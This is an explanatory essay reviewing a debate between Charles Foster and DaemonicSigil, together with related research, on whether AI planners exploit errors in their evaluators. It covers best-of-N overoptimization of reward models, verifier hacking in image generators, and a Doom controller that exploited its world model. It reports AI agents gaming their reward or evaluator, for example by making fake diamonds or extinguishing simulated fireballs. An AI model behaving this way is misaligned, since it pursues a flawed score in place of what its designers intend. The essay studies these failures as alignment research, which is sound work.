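DaemonicSigil thought this agent could still turn out misaligned, but considered the setup much more like training behavior directly. DaemonicSigil also doubted that anyone could build a very powerful AI this way, because a single reward after a long series of actions doesn't show which action earned it, so the agent learns slowly. Foster replied that related methods already did impressive things, and that the agent could do more if its actions included thoughts, such as simulating a course of action in its world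 model.

That addition could bring the original problem back. An agent that learns to simulate several options and pick the one that looks best has a planner and an evaluator again, even if its designers never built them as separate parts. Foster could reply that the agent would also learn when and what to simulate. Still, the safety of the simple version doesn't guarantee the safety of the version that plans.

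They disagreed most about ActorCriticBot, the design behind DaemonicSigil's example of the blue diamonds and the blue paint. The main question is how much the actor learns about the critic's errors.

In some methods, the actor tries an action and learns only whether it turned out better or worse than expected. In others, training calculates how the critic's score would change if the action were slightly different, and adjusts the actor to raise the score. If a bluer diamond would score higher, training pushes the actor toward bluer diamonds even if it has never produced one that blue. DaemonicSigil had the second kind of method in mind, and expected the actor to develop many internal parts that roughly predict the critic's score.

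Foster answered that the actor chooses by responding to features of its situation that have preceded high scores, not by consulting an internal copy of the critic. If no training episode involved counterfeit money, the actor never learned to pursue it, however highly the critic would score it.

Blue diamonds appeared in training, so the actor had plenty of opportunity to learn that blue is good, and using blue paint only requires it to apply that lesson to a new object. Counterfeit money never appeared in training, so it is quite possible that an actor would paint diamonds blue but never think of printing money. A more capable actor might do both if it had learned a general skill of working out what the critic would like.

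*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research organization FAR AI, gives some support to DaemonicSigil's concern. For proposals in which a helper model helps align a main system, it rates how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit the helper's weaknesses. It rates many proposals as high risk, none as risk-free, and imitation methods such as behavioral cloning as low to medium risk. The ratings are subjective, so they show what some researchers expected and can't settle whether an actor carries its critic's errors into new situations. The analysis also gives a reason to worry more about the critic's flaws than the actor's, because a flawed helper can affect the alignment of the system it trains, while a main system that is already aligned can have exploitable weaknesses without necessarily being dangerous.

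### Do the errors cancel?

DaemonicSigil accepted that no actor learns its critic perfectly, so the actor will never propose some adversarial plans. But the critic is also an imperfect copy of what the designers want. For the agent to be safe, the actor would have to miss exactly the plans the critic overrates, and DaemonicSigil asked why anyone should expect that coincidence.

If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the planner is unlikely to miss every flaw in the value function. Suppose there are ten separate flaws, and the planner has a 30% chance of finding each one. It will miss all ten less than 3% of the time. For it to miss all ten 90% of the time, its chance of finding each would have to be only about 1%.

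By Foster's argument, the errors might be related because the planner and the value function learned from the same experience. If that experience never included Liemonds, the value function never learned to reject them and the planner never learned to make them, so the two gaps wouldn't have to match by luck.

Errors that the two systems share because of missing experience may cancel, but errors that the actor learned from the critic will add up. For example, if the critic overvalued blue in training, the actor learned to go after blue, so it is more likely than an unrelated planner to find the critic's mistake.

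Even errors of the first kind cancel only while the planner stays ignorant. Suppose the agent reads a chemistry textbook and learns how to make Liemonds. The planner can now propose them, but the value function may still have had no feedback that they are worthless. This looks likely given DaemonicSigil's remark, collected in *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, that when a network learns to imitate a value function with complicated inputs, it will almost certainly be possible to find many inputs that it scores too highly. Foster didn't dispute that such inputs exist, and the textbook gives the planner a way to reach one.

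### Knowledge that the value function does not use

Foster found it odd to imagine that the planner would have information about counterfeit money but the value function wouldn't. If the world model has a feature that represents "building a money printer," the value function receives that feature too and can take it into account. He expected both the planner and the value function to generalize as the agent learns about new kinds of work and fraud.

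DaemonicSigil replied that a value function only has to output the right number, large or small, for a predicted state, and doesn't need any knowledge beyond that.

The value function may receive a signal that perfectly distinguishes Liemonds from diamonds, yet have learned to ignore it because it made no difference to reward in training. The planner can then use the shared world model to work out how to make Liemonds, and the value function will score them the same as diamonds.

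Continued training could fix this. Foster thought that any competitive agent would have to keep updating its value function while it worked. Foster and DaemonicSigil agreed that it would be disastrous to freeze the value function and keep training the rest of the agent. DaemonicSigil added that if people can't label the results of a task, they shouldn't update any of the agent's networks on it. That would seriously restrict an agent whose work people can't easily check. If the labelers can't tell Liemonds from diamonds either, further training will only make the agent better at producing Liemonds.

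Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, has suggested another way for a value function to handle new plans. He argues that people judge a new idea largely by how they feel about its familiar parts. Someone who has never heard of Liemonds may still dislike passing off a fake as real, because they already have feelings about fakes.

This would help the diamond agent if training had taught it to dislike deception and its world model described Liemonds as deceptive. But an agent that thinks of them as "clear, hard, sparkling stones, at a fiftieth of the price" will like every part of the idea. The blue paint has the same problem, since the actor already likes both diamonds and blue. An agent that values ideas by their parts can apply its values to things it has never seen, but it also applies the mistakes in those values.

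### Making a value into a target

A further objection to Foster's distinction between having a value and maximizing it is that people can notice one of their own habits, turn it into an explicit goal and pursue that goal as far as they can. Someone who has always been careful with money might decide to become as rich as possible. They may then consider moving abroad or taking over a competitor, which they would not have thought of out of habit.

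An agent could do the same with diamonds. It notices that it has always been drawn to plans that produce them and concludes, "I want as many diamonds as possible," which it can then give its planner as a goal.

Foster's defence works well against the goal "maximize my value function's output," because an agent that cares about diamonds has little reason to adopt that goal. It works less well against "get as many diamonds as possible," which sounds like what such an agent would want. If the agent's concept of a diamond includes Liemonds, the second goal also leads to Liemonds, without the agent having to think about its value function.

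How long an agent searches for plans depends on how hard it pursues its goal. An agent that wants 1,000 diamonds can stop at the first reliable way of getting them, but one that wants as many as possible has to keep comparing plans. The longer it compares them, the more it matters that Liemonds are easier to make than diamonds.

The forum discussion *I don’t think the GPS “searches over all relevant plans”* considers this question for human planners. "GPS" stands for general-purpose search, the ability to find a plan for whatever goal one has. One participant suggested that when the stakes are high, such as in a life-or-death matter, a person plans intensively and tries to track what would really happen, without relying on prior assumptions and vague feelings. Another doubted this, because people in such situations often panic. When asked what it means to optimize harder, the first participant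 listed several measures, including how good a result must be before one accepts it, how likely the plan is to succeed and how well it would survive surprises.

If the suggestion about intensive planning is right, it is a problem for Foster. The vague feelings and prior assumptions that a person sets aside when planning intensively do much to keep their plans familiar. An agent that also set them aside would lose the protection of its habits when the most was at stake. Requiring a plan to survive surprises would help against errors in the world model, but it wouldn't expose Liemonds, because the agent doesn't count getting Liemonds as a bad surprise.

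Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, doubted that Turner's proposal to train an agent around diamonds would work. He thought the agent would end up with broken fragments of what its trainers wanted. Even if one fragment really was about diamonds, he thought the best possible outcome by the standards of those fragments would probably be a universe filled with something other than diamond. This objection has most force if the agent gets anywhere near that outcome, and Foster denied that an agent with ordinary wants would try to reach it.

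### How planning ability and values generalize

Much of the dispute is about how the agent handles new situations. DaemonicSigil's attack depends on the ability to plan generalizing further than the value function. An agent trained on ordinary diamond production could then invent a new industrial process, but its value function couldn't distinguish the product from real diamonds. Foster's defence depends on the agent's interests generalizing along with its abilities. As it got better at inventing, it would mostly invent better ways of getting diamonds.

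The first half of DaemonicSigil's assumption is hard to deny for an agent that does original work. Designers who want new methods of making diamonds need a planner that can go beyond the training data, and such a planner can probably think of Liemonds too. The second half is less certain, because a value function might also generalize well, particularly if it uses the rich concepts in the world model. Nothing in the thread shows that it must generalize worse than the planner.

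Foster's strongest point is that a thought needs a cause. An agent doesn't think of a plan just because the plan would score highly. But he also claims that training gives the agent no cause to think of Liemonds, which assumes it learned particular routes to diamonds and not a general habit of looking for cheaper substitutes. Cutting costs is useful in almost every task, and an agent rewarded for replacing expensive materials with cheap ones has good reason to consider whether something cheaper than a diamond would do.

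The agent's next step depends on how it treats its own concept of a diamond. It might regard the concept as a rough guide to something in the world, as Foster did when he said that a seemingly reputable jewelry store could fool him with a fake. Such an agent would want to know that Liemonds aren't diamonds, and would reject them once it found out. Or it might consider anything its value function accepts to be good enough, as DaemonicSigil's agent does. The two agents could have behaved identically throughout training if they never encountered a fake.

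Other parts of the argument don't depend on generalization. The formula for ThermodynamicBot guarantees that inflated utilities make bad histories more likely. The setup also implies that an agent whose values fully accept Liemonds will see no error in making them. For the other two agents, DaemonicSigil and Foster differ on what happens as planning ability grows while the value function keeps the same flaws. DaemonicSigil would expect the agent to choose fakes more often, while Foster would expect it to get better at making diamonds.

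## Picking the best of many samples from a generator

Charles Foster and DaemonicSigil argued about whether a planner would find its evaluator's errors. Foster imagined drawing 10,000 images from a neural network that generates faces and keeping the five that a face classifier scored highest. He offered to bet that those five would still be faces, even if an attacker could fool the classifier.

Foster's method, which researchers call best-of-N selection, draws N samples, scores them all and keeps the best. A good generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking face, so the method only chooses among faces. A program that changes pixels directly can instead compute which slight change to each pixel raises the classifier's score fastest, make those changes and repeat. Nothing in this procedure keeps the picture looking like a face, so it can end with a huge score for something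 nobody would recognize as one.

DaemonicSigil agreed that Foster would win, but pointed out that it matters when the scoring happens. Suppose the generator learns by producing samples that a second network can't tell from real data. DaemonicSigil expected it to learn to produce adversarial samples if training also rewards it for high scores from the evaluator. When training rewards only realism, the evaluator's errors don't affect what the generator proposes.

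### How many samples are too many

Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's samples are adversarial and outscore all the others. In the earlier notation, p is at most δ + ε. One draw avoids them with probability 1 − p, and N draws all avoid them with probability (1 − p) to the Nth power. So the chance that an adversarial sample turns up, and wins, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, the chance that any one draw is adversarial, is one in a million, the chance of getting at least one adversarial image is about 1% for 10,000 draws, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. If p is one in a thousand, Foster almost certainly loses, because a batch of 10,000 would contain about ten adversarial images, enough to fill all five places.

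Extra samples also bring less and less benefit. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), if the samples' true quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N is expected to be at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, even with a perfect evaluator. That limit is 4.3 for 10,000 samples and 5.3 for a million. With p at one in a million, going from 10,000 samples to a million adds about one standard deviation of quality and raises the chance of an adversarial winner from 1% to 63%.

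Another way to measure selection is by how far it moves the output away from what the generator normally produces. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. For best-of-N it is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to about 8.2 nats at N = 10,000. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) There is also a simple limit for each single output. A sample can't win unless the generator draws it, so best-of-N can make any given output at most N times as likely. An image that the generator produces once in a billion draws will win at most once in 100,000 batches of 10,000. ThermodynamicBot has no such limit, because its weights grow exponentially with utility.

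DaemonicSigil expressed the same idea in bits of selection. Picking one image out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If it takes b bits to get an adversarial sample out of the generator, an agent can safely use slightly less than b bits. DaemonicSigil conceded that b might be so large that the problem never comes up in practice.

Selection has to stay well below b bits, not just slightly below, to make an adversarial sample unlikely. If p, the chance that a sample is adversarial, is one in a million, then b is about 20 bits, and a million draws will include an adversarial sample 63% of the time. Keeping that risk to 1% means staying almost 7 bits below b.

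The larger difficulty is that nobody knows b without looking for the samples. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 images, checks the top scorers and finds nothing wrong. The tester can be 95% confident only that p is below about three in 10,000. To be equally confident that p is below one in a million, the tester must generate and score about three million images. The result would also apply only to that generator and evaluator.

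Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version of this for evaluators in general. If two evaluators are equally good guides to quality except among the top-scoring fraction δ of samples, the quality they deliver under best-of-N can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of quality. This is the same formula as before, so a defect in the top fraction δ hardly shows until N is around 1/δ. Quality that is still rising at the largest N tested is no evidence about what happens at larger N.

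### Adversarial images within a generator's range

Several experiments count against one reply Foster could make, that p might be exactly zero because a good generator can't produce an adversarial image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and Shu (2018) trained a generator to produce images of a requested class, such as a handwritten 3. They then searched the generator's inputs for images that it was likely to produce but that a separate classifier got wrong. People who looked at these images agreed that they belonged to the requested class. The method worked on handwritten digits, house numbers and celebrity faces, and it succeeded against classifiers designed to withstand small changes to pixels.

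*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a more controlled version, where the attacker chooses which aspects of a realistic image to alter, from coarse to fine. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports that adjusting a generator's inputs can produce changes that people barely notice but that change a classifier's answer. Its test images included faces labelled male or female.

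This doesn't refute the bet, because the images were still faces, but it shows how little the bet covers. The generator guarantees only the features that all its samples share. That keeps a classifier that looks for faces from making large errors, but it doesn't protect one that looks for a feature that varies between samples, such as whether the face is a man's or a woman's.

A generator of delivery plans may only ever produce plausible courses of events, just as the output in the face example is still a face. But the evaluator has to tell the good plausible plans from the bad ones, and the generator doesn't help with that. So coverage alone gives less protection than the face example suggests.

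These experiments also don't determine p. The images came from a deliberate search, so the results show that adversarial samples exist but give little evidence of how often random draws would produce one.

### Choosing among starting noises

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran an experiment similar to Foster's. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In their setup, the starting noise determines the image. They drew many starting noises at random and kept the image that an evaluator scored highest.

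One test used 200 text prompts and about 96 candidate images per prompt. The evaluators were an aesthetic score, which predicts how people rate an image's looks; CLIPScore, which measures how well the image fits the prompt; ImageReward, which predicts people's overall preferences; and a combination of the three. A language model then graded the chosen images from 0 to 100.

| Images chosen by | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Language model's grade |
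|---|---|---|---|
| no selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 87.09 |
| all three combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.18 |

Selecting images for either attractiveness or fit to the text made the other slightly worse. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, but the overall grade rose in every case. They argue that the chosen images stay within what the generator learned, since selection doesn't change the generator. Foster's prediction therefore holds up well at around a hundred samples.

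Picking the best sample works less well when the evaluator measures the wrong thing. On a second benchmark, which tests whether an image shows what the prompt asked for, Ma and colleagues chose among about 64 candidates. The score for correct textures was 0.63 without selection. Choosing by ImageReward raised it to 0.74, while choosing by visual appeal lowered it to 0.58, though those pictures were presumably as natural as any others. In a third experiment, which used image classifiers as evaluators, the chosen images became less and less varied. Each one could look fine by itself, so checking images individually would miss the problem.

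### Best-of-N with reward models

The most careful measurements come from language models. A reward model is an evaluator that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. A language model writes N answers, and the reward model picks one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true quality of the chosen answer changes as N grows. Asking people would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model's judgments instead. They trained smaller proxy models on those judgments, used the proxies to choose answers and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

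True quality first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over an unselected answer followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. They guessed this form from values of N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance, which means at four times the KL divergence. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline is slow. If quality peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the formula would put the complete loss of the gain at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Larger proxies did better. Making the generator five times as large hardly moved the peak, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that a more capable planner will automatically exploit its evaluator sooner.

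The decline is hard to reconcile with the three premises because coverage was about as good as it could be. The proxies learned from answers from the same kind of generator. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to selection moving the answers away from the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true for very long ones.

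*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the point that an evaluator can be accurate on a generator's typical outputs and inaccurate on the outputs that best-of-N typically selects. This can happen because the training data contain few examples of the outputs that score highest in a batch of thousands. Even at N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A reward model could therefore do well in a test of average accuracy while its errors in that top 1% determine which outputs people get.

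More training data help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They also worked out a limit on the true gain in a simplified model where quality is normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

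Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence allowed for selection, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and q is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain K, the data contain too little information to rank the candidates, and further selection can only favor the evaluator's errors.

In the experiments, the best true gain at any N grew roughly in proportion to the square root of ln M as M went from 600 to 300,000. If it were exactly proportional, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would improve the best gain by only 40%. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the training labels.

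Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, look at problems with right and wrong answers, where best-of-N becomes a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few samples, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With many samples, the group with the larger spread wins, because its best score rises faster. If right answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises and later falls towards zero. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

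n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. This is very sensitive to the spreads. If right answers average one point more and the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If they differ by 0.5, it is about 7.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. Right answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

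Gui and colleagues measured how common such failures are, using 13 learned reward models, five kinds of task and 32 answers per prompt. On mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions, the top eighth of answers by score was always better than average. On programming, it was worse than average for six of the 13 models. With one of these, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was highest when picking from two programs and about 6 percentage points lower when picking from 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy, and picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered it by 8 to 17 points compared with picking one at random.

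So the values of p that matter can be far larger than one in a million. For most of these evaluators and tasks, picking the best of 32 samples did no harm, but for a few, picking the best of only two or three did.

### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

A high score can come from high quality or from a large error. How strongly it indicates quality depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose half of all plans have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0, and the evaluator adds a random error to each. A plan that scores 10 is either a good plan with an error of 9 or a worthless one with an error of 10. The table gives the odds that the plan is good under three kinds of error.

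| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 90 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 | 290 million to 1 |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Power law (density falls as 1/x³) | 2.0 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a higher score is always stronger evidence that the plan is good. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so the evidence stops improving beyond a certain score. Power-law errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are uncommon but not much rarer than large ones. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of the plan's quality, because it probably comes from an extreme error by the evaluator.

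Gui and colleagues prove the matching results for best-of-N, assuming that quality is bounded and that errors don't depend on it. As N grows, the selected sample's true quality approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to the average of an unselected sample with heavy-tailed errors. In their simulations with N up to 512, true quality always rose and then fell when the tails were heaviest. With a slightly heavy tail, it didn't fall within that range, although under the theory it must eventually do so.

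An evaluator with a blind spot behaves much like one with a heavy tail, and measuring its typical error would reveal nothing unusual.

Even when an evaluator's errors are normally distributed, best-of-N can do worse than random choice if the evaluator is less reliable about bad samples than about good ones, because the largest errors then fall on bad samples. Gui and colleagues found this in simulation even with an evaluator that ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time. The same problem could plausibly occur in planning, because bad plans often involve unfamiliar situations, where predictions are least reliable.

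### Random sampling and guided search

Everything so far assumes that the planner draws all its samples before it looks at any scores. Finding an adversarial sample then takes about 1/p draws, so one that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many. A guided search instead uses earlier scores to decide where to look next. How long it takes depends on whether the scores rise along the way to the adversarial sample, and may depend very little on how rare that sample is.

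Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. After training, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points. The researchers then started from ordinary points and moved them step by step in the direction that most increased the network's error, putting each point back on its sphere after every step. This search found mistakes close to the starting points. On the inner sphere, which has a radius of 1, the nearest mistake was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

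A simpler network, trained on a million points, had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. A trillion random draws would have about a one in 100 million chance of including an error. But the network's parameters showed that its learned boundary was wrong in 325 of the 500 directions.

Every point in these experiments was a possible piece of data, so all of them were within the data's coverage. Random sampling was safe because it selected only weakly, and guided search found mistakes by selecting more strongly among possible data. The result depends on the setting. The simpler network learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited fresh data, and the search found no mistakes in the first type of network in fewer than 100 dimensions. The mistakes were also misclassifications, which may not score high enough to be chosen as the best of N samples.

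With image generators, a guided search can also leave the range of images the generator learned to produce. In a demonstration in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), 1,000 steps of adjusting the starting noise to raise the reward pushed every sample outside that range. The generator had trained only on random noise, and the search had moved to inputs that random noise almost never resembles, such as all zeros. Keeping the noise close to its starting point isn't a reliable fix. *MIRA* (2025) points out that a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image, and reports that this kind of optimization often yields garish, unnatural pictures with high scores.

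A short guided search can optimize less strongly than random sampling, though. To limit verifier hacking, Ma and colleagues also tried starting from one noise sample, testing a couple of close neighbors, moving to the best and repeating. For the same amount of computation, this raised the aesthetic score a little less than random sampling did (6.33 against 6.38), since a local search with few steps stays near its starting point. Other kinds of guided search can be more powerful. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), a search that kept only the most promising partly finished images gave better results than random sampling while using 54% of the computation.

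DaemonicSigil also remarked that an agent could repeat the selection several times, which compounds its effect, as in Turner's planning loop. Suppose a plan has ten parts, and the planner picks the best of 10,000 options for each part before going on to the next, drawing 100,000 samples in all. Picking once among 100,000 whole plans would make any given plan at most 100,000 times as likely, but ten picks in a row can make it up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely. The planner can therefore reach a plan that the generator would never have produced in one piece, even though each part was an ordinary sample.

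## Policies trained inside a learned world model

Designers can train a policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) in advance, so that the planner doesn't have to compare plans when it acts. The policy is trained inside the world model, and training keeps whatever earns a high predicted reward. As with any trained proposer, most of the selection happens during training, and here each simulated attempt may hit on one of the model's errors. It is usually called model exploitation when the policy gains predicted reward through these errors without the same gain in reality.

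Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave a well-known early example.

### An agent that practised in its own simulation

Their test was a level of the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

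Ha and Schmidhuber trained two networks on recordings of 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. The first, an image encoder, compresses each frame into a list of 64 numbers called z. It is trained so that a decoder can rebuild the frame from z.

The other is a recurrent network, which carries a memory, called its hidden state, from step to step. The network predicts the next z from the current z, the hidden state and the player's action. A monster may or may not fire, and a single prediction would blur the two possibilities together. So the network outputs a probability distribution made of five overlapping bell curves, where one curve can represent the monster firing and another the monster waiting. It also predicts whether the player is about to die.

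The program can simulate a game without pictures or a copy of Doom. It samples the next z from this distribution, lets the policy choose an action, feeds both back into the recurrent network and repeats.

The policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the controller, has only 1,088 adjustable weights, compared with about six million in the two networks. It turns z and the hidden state directly into one of the three moves. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 versions of the controller at a time, played 16 simulated games with each, and used the scores to generate the next 64. The controller never played the real game during training.

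### The controller that put out fireballs

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish after it had begun to form. This strategy did not work in the real game, where no movement can make a fireball vanish.

This was purely a world-model error, since the designers wanted long survival and the controller achieved it in the simulation. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The random player survived for about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained little about how the game goes after that, up to 1,000 steps. Any controller that got better at surviving was bound to leave the situations the model predicted best, so the premise of coverage, that proposals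 resemble the training data, became less true as training succeeded.

### Randomness as a defence

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the simulation's randomness with a setting called temperature, written τ. At a low temperature, the simulation nearly always follows the most likely bell curve. Suppose the network assigns a 10% probability to the curve in which a monster fires. Temperature sampling usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. The chance of firing is then about 16% at τ = 1.3, 10% at τ = 1, 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and about three in ten billion at τ = 0.1.

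Controllers trained at five temperatures each played 100 real games. The ± values show how much the scores varied between games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller got an almost perfect score in the simulation but did only about as well as random movement in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber report that the simulated monsters failed to fire at this setting whatever the controller did, so it needed no clever trick to score well and could not learn to dodge.

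Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back. It also made the simulation noisier, so a series of moves that puts out a fireball only when the next few states come out just right will fail in most games. Dodging will work in nearly all of them, so training on the average score over 16 games favors dodging. At τ = 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulation and beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820.

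Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Fireballs moved unpredictably, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The controller trained at τ = 1.30 scored 339 points less in the real game than the one trained at 1.15, and barely solved the level. But it played more consistently, which Ha and Schmidhuber describe as a less risky strategy.

The simulated scores were no help in choosing the temperature, since they were highest at τ = 0.10, where the real score was lowest. Finding the best temperature, 1.15, required real games, even though the controller never learned from them.

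Noise also does little about an error that the model makes every time. If the delivery robot's world model treats the fenced rail yard as open ground, adding random traffic delays won't change that.

### What the controller could read

The controller took the recurrent network's hidden state as an input, so the planner and the evaluator shared the world model's internal representation as well as its predictions. The controller still exploited the model. Ha and Schmidhuber suspected that the sharing made this easier because the controller could explore ways to manipulate the hidden state directly. They compared it to giving a player access to the game engine's memory instead of only the screen.

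This is plausible because the hidden state helps determine what the simulation will produce next, so it may indicate that a fireball is likely before one appears in z. A controller that reads the hidden state can learn which moves prevent the fireball. But Ha and Schmidhuber didn't report training a Doom controller without the hidden state, so their results don't show how much it contributed. At τ = 0.10, the hidden state can't have mattered much, because the monsters weren't firing anyway.

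They did make that comparison in a car-racing game. A controller that saw only z scored 632. Adding an extra layer, which gave it more weights than the full version had, raised the score to 788, while giving it the hidden state instead raised it to 906. So the hidden state held information useful for driving. Unlike the Doom controller, this one trained on the real game. A trick that worked only in the simulation would not have raised its score, so training could reward it only for using the hidden state to drive better. In Doom the score came from the simulation, so the controller could use the hidden state either to dodge fireballs or to extinguish them.

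The Doom experiment is strong evidence that a shared representation is not enough to prevent adversarial plans. It is much weaker evidence against self-sampling, in which the model also generates the actions, because the recurrent network in this experiment took actions as input and did not generate them. Nothing therefore restricted the controller to the kinds of play in the recordings.

Some training methods give the planner even more access by using the gradient of the predicted reward to improve the policy. A survey also called *World Models* (2026) describes these methods as potentially very efficient but more vulnerable to the model's errors.

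Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, ran into this problem. They trained a network to revise plans using the predicted value of the current plan and its gradient. When they looked at failures on a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, they found that one of their world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They had limited each action to a range based on the demonstrations to keep plans within what the model had learned. A near miss can presumably consist entirely of ordinary movements, which would explain why the limit didn't prevent the error.

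### How a small error can reverse the order of two policies

The networks of 2018 were small, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even a highly accurate world model is almost always exploitable, where exploitation is defined in terms of how the model ranks policies.

Let J(π) be the value of policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect when a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

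J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The policy with the higher value under the model has the lower real value. Both values use the same reward function, so the definition covers world-model errors but not value errors.

Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for every day it can work, and γ is 0.99. It can always take the river road or always take the hill road. The river road is safe, but the hill road has a 1% chance each day of wrecking the robot permanently. The world model has these risks reversed.

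A robot that never gets wrecked has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a 1% daily risk, the value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

| Policy | Real value | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the river road | 100 | 50 |
| Always the hill road | 50 | 100 |

The model's prediction for any single day is off by one percentage point, yet it ranks a policy above one worth twice as much. The error would also be easy to miss in testing, because a robot that took the hill road 100 times would have a 37% chance of coming through unharmed.

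The example adapts one from the paper's proofs, but the main theorem is more general. It shows that, with a finite number of states and actions, the model is exploitable whenever the set of allowed policies includes at least one policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. The theorem excludes models that rank all the policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy has the same value either in reality or in the model. The Doom simulation at τ = 0.10 came close to the second exception.

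The proof compares the small change to a policy that raises its real value fastest with the one that raises its predicted value fastest. If these point in different directions, some small change raises the predicted value while lowering the real one, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout even a small region, the two rankings must agree everywhere.

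The paper shows that when a model ranks policies wrongly, reversed pairs exist even among policies arbitrarily close to the best possible value. Keeping a policy near familiar behavior can make the reversals smaller or rarer, but it won't generally eliminate them. The theorem doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a short fixed list of policies, and the paper leaves open when an imperfect model can safely rank such a list.

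A further theorem limits how large the reversals can be. Let η be the model's largest prediction error, measured as the greatest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. In the example η is 0.01. Let m be the size of reversal that the designers can tolerate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model and reality can't disagree about a pair by more than m each as long as

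1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + m + √((1 − m)² + 4m/η)]

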